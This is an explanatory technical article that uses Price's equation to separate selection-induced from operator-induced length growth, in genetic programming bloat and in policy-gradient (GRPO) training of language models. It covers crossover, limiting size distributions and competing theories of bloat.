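# Operator-induced and selection-induced length growth in genetic programming and in policy-gradient training of language models

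## What does it mean for the operator, rather than selection, to make outputs longer?

Genetic programming (GP) is a search method that keeps a population of computer programs, copies the fitter ones and varies the copies. In policy-gradient training, a language model writes several answers to a question, a checker scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the better answers more probable. Although the two methods have few mechanisms in common, the outputs of both often get longer as the process runs, sometimes without getting better.

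Outputs can grow longer for two reasons. Longer outputs may score better, in which case any procedure that favours high scores will produce more of them. Or the procedure that turns scores into new programs or new parameters may lengthen outputs by itself, even if longer outputs don't score better. Price's equation, from evolutionary biology, separates these two effects.

### Genetic programming and bloat

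A program in GP is usually a tree. Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, give the example max(x+x, x+3*y), which has the function max at its root, two additions below it, and variables and constants at its leaves. The size of a program is the number of nodes in its tree, which is nine in this example.

A genetic programming run starts from a population of random program trees, normally 500 or more. The system runs each program on a set of test inputs and assigns it a fitness score for how close its behaviour comes to what the user wants. It then picks parents, favouring fitter programs, most commonly by tournament selection, which draws a few programs at random and takes the fittest. Only the ranking of the programs affects this choice, not the size of the differences in their fitness. The parents supply the material for a new generation, and the cycle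 repeats, typically for ten to fifty generations.

Subtree crossover traditionally makes about 90% of the new programs. It picks a random node in each of two parents and replaces the subtree at the first node with a copy of the subtree at the second. For example, it can turn (x+y)+3 into (x/2)+3 by replacing x+y with x/2 from (y+1)*(x/2). The child has five nodes, the same as its first parent, because both subtrees have three. If crossover had picked the root of the second parent, it would have inserted all seven of that parent's nodes, and the child would have had nine. If it had picked a leaf there, the child would have had three. Crossover therefore lengthens some programs and shortens others. On average it inserts as many nodes as it removes, but it changes the distribution of sizes. Mutation, which typically makes only about 1% of the new programs, replaces a random subtree with a newly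 generated one.

No step in this cycle is designed to produce long programs. In the early 1990s, however, researchers began to notice that the average program size in a population would stay roughly level for some generations and then climb quickly, usually without a corresponding rise in fitness. They called growth without such a rise bloat. Poli and colleagues warn against equating all growth with bloat, because a run that begins with tiny random programs may need larger ones to handle all the test cases. Bloat is a problem because large programs are slow to run and hard to read, and may do worse on new inputs.

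### Training a language model by policy gradient

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, its parameters determine the probability of every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the system samples one. This rule for assigning probabilities is called the policy, π. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

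Suppose the prompt x is a mathematics problem, and the reward r(y) for a response y is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Training should raise the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible responses of π(y) r(y). Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, go through the derivation of the basic method, REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. The reward does not depend on the parameters, so only π(y) needs differentiating. The gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y), and substituting this turns the sum back into an average over responses that the model itself would write:

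gradient of expected reward = E[ r(y) × Σ over tokens t of ∇ log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) ]

In practice, policy-gradient training samples some responses and, for each one, adjusts the parameters slightly so that every token in it becomes more probable, in proportion to the reward. All the tokens in a response get the same credit, regardless of which ones made the answer right.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the raw formula can raise probabilities but never directly lower them, and it is noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero, but it reduces the noise considerably. The difference, called the advantage, is how much better a response scored than the baseline, which here is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. If one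 of four responses is correct, the other three average 0, so its advantage is 1. For each wrong response, the others average 1/3, so its advantage is −1/3. The update raises the probability of each token in the correct response and lowers the probability of each token in the wrong ones.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, works this way. Its baseline is the mean reward of the whole group, including the response being scored. It also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the scale of the advantages but not their signs. Earlier methods generally trained a second model to predict the baseline. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often samples far more responses per prompt because it has no such model and the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the others in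 its group.

If all the responses to a prompt are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient, apart from an optional penalty for straying from a reference model. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a training set-up that excludes such samples. The corresponding situation in GP is flat fitness, where every program has the same fitness, but the system still chooses parents at random and crossover still cuts and joins them.

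### Price's equation

George Price published his equation in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes between a set of parents and their offspring. Let the trait be length. Write z for the length of a parent, w for the number of offspring it leaves, and Δz for the difference between the average length of its offspring and its own length. Then

change in mean length = Cov(w, z)/mean(w) + E[w × Δz]/mean(w)

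The equation follows from counting each parent w times among the offspring, which gives a mean offspring length of E[w(z + Δz)]/mean(w). Subtracting the parents' mean length turns the part containing z into the covariance term and leaves the part containing Δz as the second term. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) calls the first term selection and the second transmission. The selection term is positive when longer parents leave more offspring, and the transmission term is positive when offspring tend to be longer than their own parents.

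Take four programs with 4, 8, 12 and 16 nodes, and suppose they leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 offspring.

| Parent's length | Offspring | Lengths of exact copies | Lengths if the operator adds one node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | – | – |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| 16 | 2 | 16, 16 | 17, 17 |
| Mean: 10 | Mean: 1 | Mean: 13 | Mean: 14 |

With exact copying, selection alone raises the mean length from 10 to 13 nodes, and the covariance is 3. If the operator also adds one node to each copy, the mean rises to 14, and the transmission term is 1. If fitness were flat and each parent had one offspring, the covariance would be zero and the mean would rise only to 11, entirely because of the operator.

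The two kinds of growth follow from the two terms. Selection-induced growth is a rise in mean length because longer items score better, so the procedure copies or reinforces them more. Operator-induced growth is a change in length that comes from the procedure for producing new items, not from what the score favours. In language-model training it is also called optimiser-induced growth. Neither is the same as bloat, which depends on whether the extra length improves the score. Selection-induced growth may improve it a great deal, for example when hard problems need long programs.

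Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, was among the first to bring Price's equation into the theory of evolutionary algorithms. Bassett, Potter and De Jong (2004), in *Looking Under the EA Hood with Price's Equation*, made it a tool for monitoring a run. In their version, w counts the children to which a parent contributed any material, so a child produced by crossover can count for both parents, and the second term is split into one part for each operator.

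Their results also show how the equation can mislead. They tracked fitness, not length, while an evolutionary algorithm searched for the maximum of a standard test function. In 100 runs with one kind of mutation, the average effects of crossover and mutation were both near zero, and selection appeared to account for all the change in fitness. But crossover produced some children much better than their parents and others much worse, and selection could then favor the better ones. This form of mutation produced little such variation. Similarly, an operator whose transmission term for length is zero may still determine which lengths selection can choose among.

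The second term also depends partly on selection, because it weights each parent by w. Suppose an operator adds two nodes to each copy of the 16-node program and leaves other copies alone. When fitness is flat, the operator adds 0.5 nodes to the mean length. With the offspring numbers in the table, it adds 1, because the 16-node program now has two copies. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, splits the term into the plain average of Δz and a covariance between w and Δz. A flat-fitness run measures the plain average, so such runs are a good way to isolate an operator's effect.

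A more basic objection is that an identity cannot explain anything. Some critics have compared Price's equation to a footballer who says that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner grants that the equation predicts nothing but defends it as a definition of selection, which is roughly how it is used here. Identifying causes requires more than the equation. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, argues that a split of this kind is pure algebra until someone specifies a comparison by stating what changes and what stays fixed. Such a comparison is easy to arrange in GP. Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, evolved programs by mutation to steer an artificial ant along a trail, with fitness selection switched on in some runs and off in others. They used Price's theorem to support the comparison and attributed the growth to selection.

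### Why the distinction matters, and the question for language models

Selection-induced growth comes from the score, so if it is unwelcome, the remedy is to change the score, for example by subtracting a penalty for each node. Operator-induced growth comes from the search procedure, so the remedy is to change the procedure. In the example of the four programs, fitness is flat and the operator adds one node per copy. A designer who leaves the operator alone and penalizes length can hold the mean at 10 only if selection lowers it by one node every generation, say by giving the 16-node program's single offspring to the 12-node program. That would stop the growth, but the score would penalize long programs for something the operator did, and on a real problem some of those programs would be the good ones.

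In language-model training, the counterpart of the operator is the optimiser, meaning every step between the advantages and the new parameters. One part of it, the loss normalisation, deals with length directly. It is the choice of what to divide the sum of a response's token contributions by. The REINFORCE gradient above does not divide this sum. Wang and colleagues' version for language models divides it by the length of the response, although the derivation does not produce that division, and the GRPO gradient in *DeepSeekMath* does the same. The loss normalisation is not part of the reward, and an engineer can change it without changing the checker that marks answers right or wrong. If it makes responses longer, the growth looks like an artefact of the procedure.

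The main question is whether the loss normalisation in language-model training is an operator in this sense. There is some reason to use the same vocabulary, since Frank shows that a Price-style split covers gradient descent on a single set of parameters as well as change in a population. But the trait he considers is the parameters themselves, not output length, and length fits the split awkwardly. Crossover takes a program and returns one of a different size, whereas a policy-gradient update changes only a response's probability, so a 300-token answer still has 300 tokens afterwards. The normalisation alters how strongly each response counts, which seems closer to w than to Δz.

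Frank also points out that w in Price's equation is actual reproductive success, which need not match the performance score when other forces act on it. A distortion of w by the optimiser would therefore count in the selection term even if the score did not depend on length. The algebra and the causal definition might then classify the same growth differently. Changing the divisor while keeping the reward the same would show whether the normalisation affects response length.

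## What does crossover do to program length when fitness plays no part?

When all programs have the same fitness, any change in program size comes from the variation operator or from chance. Subtree crossover makes most of the new programs, so its effect matters most. On average, it does not change the population's mean program size, but it spreads the sizes out until there are many small programs and a few very large ones.

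### Why the mean stays the same

In the earlier example, the whole of (y+1)*(x/2) replaces x+y in (x+y)+3, producing a child with nine nodes. If the system also makes the opposite exchange, the other child is just x+y, with three nodes. The two children have twelve nodes in total, as the parents did, so one child gains as many nodes as the other loses.

Many systems keep only one child from each crossover, but average program size still doesn't change as long as the system treats the two parents alike. With flat fitness, it draws both parents at random from the same population and picks a node in each by the same rule. The removed and inserted subtrees therefore have the same expected size, so the child's expected size is the population mean. Poli and McPhee (2003), in *General Schema theory for genetic programming with subtree-swapping crossover*, derived an equation for how size evolves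 under operators of this kind, and later work takes the conservation of mean size from that paper.

A parent's children can still differ from it in average length. The effect is easiest to see in linear programs, where every function takes one argument, so the tree is a chain ending in a single leaf. *Using schema theory to explore interactions of multiple operators* (McPhee and Poli, 2002) describes a version in which crossover picks a random node in one chain, removes everything from there to the end, and attaches the end of another chain, cut in the same way. A program of length L loses (L+1)/2 nodes on average and gains (m+1)/2, where m is the mean length in the population. Its children therefore average (L+m)/2 nodes, halfway between the parent's length and the mean. If m is 10, a 30-node program has children that average 20 nodes, and a 2-node program has children that average 6. In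 Price's equation, Δz is therefore negative for parents longer than the mean and positive for shorter ones, and it averages zero when fitness is flat.

### Where the lengths settle in linear programs

Despite this pull towards the mean, each crossover also spreads the lengths out. Suppose every program in a population has ten nodes. The front part that a child inherits has between 0 and 9 nodes and the rear part between 1 and 10, with all hundred combinations equally likely. Ten of the combinations give a child of length 10, one gives a child of length 1 and one gives a child of length 19. A generation later, two of the 19-node programs could produce a child with 37 nodes. A program must have at least one node but has no maximum length, so if a few programs become very long, many others must be short for the mean to stay at 10.

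Poli and McPhee (2001), in *Exact Schema Theorems for GP with One-Point and Standard Crossover*, studied where this process ends in an infinite population. The proportion of programs with length n approaches

P(n) = n (1 − r)² r^(n−1), where r = (m − 1)/(m + 1)

Here n is a positive whole number, m is the mean length, and r is between 0 and 1. A larger r makes the proportions fall more slowly at great lengths. The formula is a discrete version of the gamma distribution.

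A short calculation confirms that crossover leaves this distribution unchanged. A program of length N > i yields a front part of i nodes with probability 1/N, so summing P(N)/N over all N > i gives the overall probability of such a part, (1−r)r^i. Similarly, the probability of a rear part with j nodes is (1−r)r^(j−1). The two parts come from different parents, so their probabilities multiply, and for a child of length n = i+j the product is (1−r)²r^(n−1) wherever the parts join. They can join in n places, so the total probability of length n is n(1−r)²r^(n−1), which equals P(n).

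For a mean length of 10, r is 9/11. The most common length is 5, at 7.4% of programs, and about 9% of programs have length 1 or 2. Roughly 62% have ten nodes or fewer, while 8% have more than twenty and 1.6% have more than thirty. Poli and McPhee summarize crossover as sampling short structures exponentially more often than long ones. This describes lengths above 5 well, but at this mean, programs of length 1 are less common than programs of length 5.

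### Trees that branch

Most GP programs are branching trees rather than chains. If every function has arity *a* (takes *a* arguments), a tree with *n* functions has *an* + 1 nodes, of which (*a* − 1)*n* + 1 are leaves. In *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006) proposed a limiting distribution for the sizes of such trees, partly by argument and partly by an informed guess.

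They reasoned that repeated crossover eventually breaks up any relation between the different parts of a tree. A branching process has the same property. It builds a tree by making each node a function with some fixed probability p and a leaf otherwise, regardless of the other nodes. For chains, however, such a process gives proportions without the factor n in the formula above. Poli and colleagues therefore multiplied the branching-process probability of each size by the size itself, and rescaled the results to add up to one:

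Pr{n} = (1 − ap) × C(an+1, n) × (1 − p)^((a−1)n+1) × p^n

In this formula n counts functions, not nodes, and C(an+1, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from an+1. Statisticians call this family the Lagrange distribution of the second kind. The requirement that the mean size stay at its initial value, µ, determines p:

p = [2µ + a − 1 − √((2µ + a − 1)² − 4(µ² − 1))] / [2a(µ + 1)]

With a = 1, p reduces to (µ−1)/(µ+1), which is the r of the linear case.

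Branching makes tiny programs far more common. For functions of two arguments and a mean of 27.26 nodes, p is about 0.397, and the formula predicts that 12.5% of programs have one node, 9.0% have three and 7.1% have five. One node is the most common size, despite the much larger mean. In a population of chains with the same mean, only 0.5% of programs would have one node. Crossover produces a single leaf only when it cuts the first parent at the root and takes a leaf from the second. In the binary population, the probability is 21% for the root cut and 60% for the leaf, since more than half the nodes of a binary tree are leaves. A chain has only one leaf, so both probabilities are about 7%.

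There are also very few possible small programs, so crossover keeps making the same ones. Using this mean and figures that correspond to two functions and two kinds of leaf, Poli and colleagues calculated that a particular one-node program turns up once every 16 crossovers and a particular three-node program once every 89. For a particular 21-node program, the calculated rate is less than one in 77 million. The true rate is even lower, because their count of possible programs leaves out the different shapes a 21-node tree can have.

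Dignum and Poli, in *Crossover, Sampling, Bloat and the Harmful Effects of Size Limits*, use an extension to mixed arities that they had published in 2007:

Pr{n} = (1 − āp) × Γ(ān+2) / [Γ((ā−1)n+2) × Γ(n+1)] × (1 − p)^((ā−1)n+1) × p^n

ā is the average arity of the functions, weighted by each function's chance of being chosen when the system builds the initial trees. For example, the artificial ant problem has two functions with two arguments and one with three, so ā is 7/3. The gamma function, Γ, extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole.

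With mixed arities, the number of functions no longer determines the number of nodes. For example, three nodes may be one binary function and two leaves, or two unary functions and one leaf. Dignum and Poli therefore use an approximation for lengths ℓ > 1. They substitute n = (ℓ−1)/ā into the formula and divide the result by ā so that the proportions still add up to about one.

To see how this affects search, they also ran the ant problem with constant fitness, using 1,000 programs over 200 generations, and averaged the results of 100 runs. By the end, crossover made very few new programs, and most of its output was short programs it had already made. Capping length at 25, 50 or 100 nodes made the shortest programs even more common.

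### How closely real populations match

The distribution for chains can be derived algebraically, but Poli and colleagues could not prove that crossover leaves their distribution for branching trees unchanged, so they tested it in two other ways.

Two tests strongly support the proposed distribution, though they do not prove it. The first ran GP with crossover alone, using populations of 100,000 programs for 500 generations. Each run used functions of a single arity, from 1 to 5, and started with full trees of the same size. The final histograms lay very close to the predicted curves. The second test put the proposed distribution into an exact equation for one generation of crossover and compared the resulting distribution with the original. For binary trees with a mean size of 27.26, the relative error was between 0.02% and 0.05%, partly because the sums were cut off at five times the mean.

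Dignum and Poli also used 100,000 programs and 500 generations, and for binary trees they averaged twenty runs. The fit was close for all four of their function sets, with small deviations at the shortest lengths, where their approximation is weakest. Both groups judged the histograms by eye and gave no measure of fit for them.

| Runs | Arities of the functions | Mean size at the start | Mean size after 500 generations |
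|---|---|---|---|
| Poli and colleagues | 2 | 31 | 27.26 |
| Poli and colleagues | 3 | 121 | 109.10 |
| Poli and colleagues | 4 | 341 | 361.73 |
| Dignum and Poli | 2 | 15.0 | 14.49 |
| Dignum and Poli | 1, 2 | 8.13 | 8.51 |
| Dignum and Poli | 2, 2, 3 | 32.12 | 33.22 |
| Dignum and Poli | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 25.38 | 23.76 |

The mean fell in four cases and rose in three, by up to 12%, which looks like chance. This drift limits what the tests can show. The formula needs a mean, and Poli and colleagues used 27.26 in their calculations for binary trees, the mean to which the population had drifted, not the initial 31. The match therefore confirms the predicted shape of the length distribution around whatever mean the population has. Support for the claim that the expected mean does not change comes mainly from the argument from symmetry.

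### Drift in small populations

Chance affects mean program length more in populations of ordinary size. The random error in a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of programs, so with the same spread of lengths, random changes in the mean each generation are about fourteen times as large in a population of 500 as in one of 100,000.

Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, evolved 500 programs made of two-argument logical functions for thousands of generations. With selection switched off, their average size rose and fell in what looked like a random walk. Crossing two single-leaf programs can only produce another single leaf, so a population that shrinks to nothing but single leaves stays that way. This can happen even though crossover conserves the expected mean size, because most runs could collapse to tiny trees while a few grew large enough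 to keep the average over all runs the same. One flat-fitness run that grows for a while is therefore weak evidence that crossover lengthens programs, and an experimenter needs many runs or a very large population to test for such an effect.

Langdon also compared the limiting distribution with a population under selection in which nearly every program already had the maximum fitness. At generation 2,500 the average tree had 82,482 nodes. The formula predicted both tails and roughly where the peak would be, but tree sizes were more tightly clustered than it predicted. Langdon attributes this to the small amount of selection that remained, so the formula predicts exact proportions poorly when fitness varies even slightly.

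Chu and Rowe (2008), in *Crossover operators to control size growth in linear GP*, found that mean length wandered similarly in populations of 1,000 strings of zeros and ones. Their basic operator joined the front of one string to the back of another. Over one flat-fitness run, the mean length was just under 380 and the standard deviation was 346, with occasional sharp increases in length. The linear formula with a fixed mean of 380 gives a standard deviation of about 269, and much of the difference is probably due to the wandering mean. The frequency of long strings fell roughly exponentially with length, as earlier theory had predicted for an infinite population.

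The result depends on the operator, however. When Chu and Rowe required each child to be within 10% of the length of its first parent, the population settled on short strings. The initial strings had up to 2,000 positions, but the longest in the second half of the run had about 200. They explain that long strings can change length by many more positions at a time than short ones, so a population that has become short tends to remain short.

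### Keijzer and Foster's crossover bias

Dignum and Poli use "crossover bias" to mean the oversampling of short programs, but Keijzer and Foster (2007), in *Crossover Bias in Genetic Programming*, use it to mean a change in visitation length. Visitation length is the sum of the sizes of all the subtrees in a tree, including the tree itself, so it depends on how lopsided the tree is as well as how large. A chain of seven nodes has a visitation length of 7+6+5+4+3+2+1 = 28, while a seven-node binary tree with its four leaves at the same depth has 17.

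When crossover replaces one subtree with another, the subtree rooted at each node above the cut grows or shrinks by the difference in size. A deeper cut has more nodes above it. Before crossover, small subtrees may tend to lie deep and large ones near the root. But the size of the inserted subtree doesn't depend on the depth of the cut, so deep positions then receive larger subtrees than they had. This raises the average visitation length but not the average size. Keijzer and Foster express this bias as a covariance between subtrees' sizes and their levels in the trees.

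In the population of ten-node chains, the covariance between the lengths of the parts before and after a random cut is −8.25. One generation of crossover raises the average visitation length by 8.25, from 55 to 63.25, while the mean length remains 10. Once the chains reach their limiting distribution, the lengths of the two parts are independent, so the covariance is zero and the average visitation length stays at 79.75.

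Keijzer and Foster's bias concerns a single generation and a quantity that combines size and shape, whereas the limiting distributions describe only size after many generations. Keijzer and Foster conjectured that the bias directly determines the distribution of sizes. The chains are consistent with this, since the bias disappears when their lengths stop changing, but they are too simple to show whether the conjecture holds for branching trees.

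When fitness is flat, symmetric subtree crossover changes how common each length is but leaves the expected mean length unchanged, so crossover bias is not a form of growth in either sense. McPhee and Poli even remark that crossover's bias toward short strings "in some senses, works against bloat". The shape of the length distribution can matter a great deal once fitness selection starts to discard the short programs, and a technique called operator equalisation controls that shape directly.

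## Why do programs grow once fitness selects among them?

When fitness varies, selection can choose parents that are longer on average than the population. Symmetric crossover preserves the parents' expected mean size, so the expected mean can rise only if selection picks long programs more often than their share of the population would suggest. There are four main explanations for why it might do so, and they differ in how much they depend on crossover.

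### The size-evolution equation

Poli and McPhee later simplified their 2003 equation for program size. In the form that Poli and colleagues give, it is

E[µ(t+1)] = Σ ℓ × p(ℓ, t)

Here µ(t+1) is the mean size in the next generation, p(ℓ, t) is the probability that selection picks a program of size ℓ from generation t, and the sum runs over all sizes. If Φ(ℓ, t) is the proportion of programs that have size ℓ, subtracting the current mean gives

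E[µ(t+1) − µ(t)] = Σ ℓ × (p(ℓ, t) − Φ(ℓ, t))

The equation holds for any selection method and any symmetric subtree crossover, meaning the choice of cut points doesn't depend on which parent was drawn first. The argument used for the flat-fitness case still applies, because both parents come from the same selected pool.

The four programs in the earlier example have 4, 8, 12 and 16 nodes. If selection picks them with probabilities 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, their mean size weighted by those probabilities is 13 nodes, the same mean that exact copying produced. Crossover would vary the children's sizes, but their expected mean would still be 13.

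Poli and McPhee (2014) rewrote the equation in *Parsimony pressure made easy* to show its relation to Price's equation. The sum on the right is the covariance between a program's size and its expected reproductive success relative to the average. There is no transmission term because its expected value is zero.

In a tutorial on GP theory, Langdon applied the same idea to tournament selection. In a large population with t programs in each tournament, a program that outranks a fraction x of the others wins t × x^(t−1) times as many tournaments as the average program. When t is seven, the best program wins seven times as many as the average, and the median program wins about a ninth as many. Langdon averaged 50 runs on a curve-fitting problem and used the covariance in each generation to predict the change in mean length in the next.

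The equation limits the possible explanations for growth, but doesn't itself explain it. For programs to grow, selection must, on average, pick some short sizes less often than their share of the population and some longer sizes more often.

### Growth with selection on and off

Langdon and Poli switched selection on and off in their ant experiment and concluded that selection caused the programs to grow. The ant moves over a 32 by 32 grid with 89 food pellets along a twisting trail. Its program combines moves, turns, a test for food ahead and functions that run their arguments in order. Fitness is the number of pellets eaten.

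According to Banzhaf and Bakurov's *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (2024), Walter Tackett found in 1994 that average growth was proportional to selection pressure and that bloat did not occur when the system ignored fitness. The proportionality is further evidence because it links the amount of growth to the strength of selection, not just to its presence.

These comparisons show that growth requires selection. They don't rule out a role for the operator, because every run with selection also used an operator to produce the programs being selected.

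### Crossover bias: short programs that fail

According to the crossover-bias theory, programs grow because crossover creates many very short programs that selection then removes. On almost any practical problem, these programs are too small to do well, so they rarely become parents, and the parents are longer than average. Crossover then creates more very short programs without lowering the expected mean length, and the cycle repeats.

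Suppose selection discards the programs with one or two nodes from the earlier population of chains, which had a mean length of 10, and treats all the others alike. The mean then rises to 10.8. The next round of crossover leaves the expected mean at 10.8, but 5.3% of the children again have one or two nodes. Discarding them raises the mean to 11.3. If the system had copied the parents exactly instead of using crossover, there would have been nothing to discard and the mean would have stayed at 10.8.

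Banzhaf and Bakurov also describe a 2007 result by Dignum and Poli that growth is stronger if crossover has time to spread the sizes out before selection begins. Until the sizes spread out, selection has few small programs to discard. In the chains, if every program starts with ten nodes, only 3% of the first children have one or two nodes, and discarding them raises the mean to just 10.3.

How long this growth can continue depends on the shape of the programs. For chains with a mean length of 100 nodes, only 0.1% of programs in the limiting distribution have one or two nodes, and removing them adds about 0.1 nodes to the mean. Binary trees keep producing tiny programs for much longer. At a mean of 1,001 nodes, 1.7% would still be single leaves, and removing those alone would add about 17 nodes to the mean in one generation.

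*The impact of population size on code growth in GP* (Poli, McPhee and Vanneschi, 2008) pointed out two weaknesses in the original theory: it assumed a population large enough to contain programs of all relevant sizes, and it did not define what it meant for short programs to be unfit. The refined theory predicts that small populations bloat more slowly than large ones, and that bloat occurs only where short programs are less fit than longer ones in a sample that favours fitter programs. This condition is sensible because a typical random program may be useless at any length, and selection mostly compares the better ones. Experiments on two standard GP problems supported the refined theory.

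### Drift: more long programs of the same fitness

According to the drift explanation, also known as the nature of program search spaces theory, once a population has a good program, most new programs are worse or equally good. Selection removes the worse ones, so the search wanders among programs with the same fitness. There are far more long programs than short ones at any given fitness, so the search tends to find longer ones.

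There is good support for the claim that long programs with a given fitness outnumber short ones. Above a certain size, the proportion of programs that compute a given function hardly changes with size. Poli and colleagues illustrate this with trees of NAND gates for all 256 possible logical functions of three inputs. But the total number of programs grows exponentially with size. With four binary functions and six kinds of leaf, adding one function and one leaf to a large tree multiplies the number of possible trees by almost 96. If the proportion with a given fitness stays the same, the number of programs with that fitness grows by the same factor.

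However, the greater number of long programs cannot by itself produce growth under symmetric crossover. Long programs also vastly outnumber short ones when fitness is flat, yet the expected mean size does not change, because crossover does not sample all possible programs equally. The drift explanation therefore needs a reason why children that keep their parents' fitness are longer than those that lose it. In Langdon's tutorial, the reason is that some programs resist disruption better than others, and each fit child tends to be larger than its parents.

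The theory does better at predicting the shape of programs. If evolution moves randomly among equally fit trees, it should find the most common tree shapes. A random binary tree with a million nodes is typically about 2,500 levels deep, whereas a full one has 20 levels. Langdon reported that populations moved towards the depths typical of random trees. Mean depth rose by about 2.4 levels per generation on a curve-fitting problem and 0.6 on a logical one. If depth rises steadily and trees keep this typical shape, size should grow at most with the square of the number of generations. The fitted exponents rose to averages of 1.9 and 1.5 in these experiments, below the limit of 2. But the steady rise in depth was observed rather than derived from the theory, so the result mainly supports the claim about shape and provides little evidence about what drives the growth.

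A newer theory also attributes growth to the search space, but it relies on fitness improvements rather than equal fitness. *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025) studies linear programs, which are sequences of instructions, and measures a program's distance from a target by the number of edits between them. For a given distance, a new program sampled from the next larger size is expected to come closer to the target. In the paper's experiments, programs grew consistently even though the operators were equally likely to add and remove instructions.

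### Removal bias: small cuts do less harm

Some code in a program is inactive, meaning that it never runs or that the program discards its output. The removal-bias theory holds that inactive code tends to lie in small subtrees low in the tree. When crossover replaces an inactive subtree, the child keeps its parent's fitness. The size of the inserted subtree doesn't depend on the size of the removed one, so on average the inserted subtree is larger, and the children that keep their parents' fitness are larger than their parents.

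In a population of identical seven-node binary trees with all four leaves at the same depth, a random cut removes one node with probability 4/7, three nodes with probability 2/7, and the whole tree with probability 1/7. The subtree inserted in its place is drawn the same way from another tree, so it averages 2.43 nodes. If replacing a leaf never harms the program and replacing anything larger always does, the unharmed children average 7 − 1 + 2.43 = 8.43 nodes, while the average over all children is still 7. Selection that removes the harmed children therefore raises the mean by 1.43 nodes.

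This mechanism and crossover bias differ in which children selection rejects. Here, a child fails because it lost an important part of its parent, whatever the child's size. In this example, a harmed child can have as many as 11 nodes, when a whole tree replaces a three-node subtree.

### Protection: code that absorbs the damage

The protection theory, which Tackett credited to Andrew Singleton, also depends on code that has no effect. Crossover often makes a program worse when it changes code that matters. If a program has 10 important nodes, half of all random cuts fall on them when it has 20 nodes in total, but only a tenth do when it has 100. The longer program is no better at the task, but its offspring are more likely to keep its fitness, so it has more descendants over several generations. In a closely related theory, replication accuracy, the advantage is having offspring that behave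 like their parent.

Protection fits the size-evolution equation, but its effect on length is delayed by a generation. Two programs of equal fitness have the same chance of becoming parents, whatever their length. In the next generation, more of the short program's children are damaged than the long program's. The damaged children usually inherit most of the short program's code, so they tend to be short too, and their lower fitness makes them less likely to be selected as parents.

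In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2022) inserted random values into large, highly evolved trees as they ran. Across more than 9.7 million insertions, 99.7% of test outputs did not change. The chance that a disturbance reached the output fell exponentially with its depth, at a rate between e^(−depth/3) and e^(−depth/5), so a disturbance 15 levels down is 0.7% to 5% as likely to reach the output as one at the root. Depth can therefore protect a tree even where its code is active, because each function a value passes through may lose some of the information.

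### The dispute over drift

Soule and Heckendorn (2002), in *An Analysis of the Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming*, compared the size of the branch that crossover removed with the change in fitness that followed. Larger removals tended to do more harm, while the size of the added branch had a much weaker relation to fitness. Removal bias requires this asymmetry, in which small removals are safe and the size of the added branch matters little. They also found that extra mutations of single nodes increased growth, as the protection theory predicts. They concluded that the results supported removal bias and protection, and seemed to refute drift.

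The evidence for removal bias is more direct than the evidence against drift. The correlations show which individual crossovers preserve fitness, but not how many long programs share a given fitness, and both removal bias and drift could affect a search. Large branches are also nearer the root, so the correlations don't show whether a removal does harm because of its size or its position. Removal bias requires only that larger removals tend to do more harm, whichever is the cause.

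Supporters of drift had already argued that the other theories describe details of a more general process. In *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, Langdon, Soule and colleagues (1999) tested the protective-code explanation and found it incomplete. They attributed bloat mainly to how fitness is distributed across the space of possible programs, and they related its particular mechanisms to the shape of that space. On this view, removal bias explains how a tree lengthens without losing fitness, and the large number of long programs explains why it can always grow further. Soule co-authored both this work and the later paper that seemed to refute drift, so the researchers do not divide neatly into two groups.

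Banzhaf and Langdon used a much simpler model in *Some considerations on the reason for bloat* (2002). Each program has only a fitness and amounts of active and inactive code, and mutation changes these amounts without a bias towards larger or smaller sizes. Simulations matched predictions of both the drift and the protection theories. The model has no trees, so it has no small subtrees near the leaves and no subtree crossover. Growth of this kind can therefore happen without removal bias or crossover bias, although this does not show how much either contributes in real GP.

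### Growth after fitness has converged

Very long runs provide the strongest evidence on how these mechanisms work over time. Langdon's 2017 experiments evolved programs to solve the 6-multiplexer, a logical function in which two inputs determine which of the other four becomes the output. Fitness was the number of correct answers across all 64 input combinations. Tournaments of seven selected the parents, and crossover produced every child. Runs lasted 10,000 generations unless a tree reached a million nodes first.

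Programs kept growing after one had reached full marks, and even after the whole population had. In a typical run, all 500 trees first had full marks in generation 312. Selection continued weakly after that because crossover still damaged a few children. About a third of later generations contained no damaged trees, 28% contained one and 18% contained two. A single damaged tree affects about 14 of the 1,000 tournaments that choose the next parents.

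Langdon examined 6,695 damaged children in one run, all from parents that both had full marks. About 51% were smaller than the parent that supplied their root, 30% were larger and 19% were the same size. Which parents had damaged children mattered much more, because 90% of the parents that supplied the root were smaller than the population average. Selection therefore removed the children of small trees more often, which was enough to keep the average tree growing over thousands of generations.

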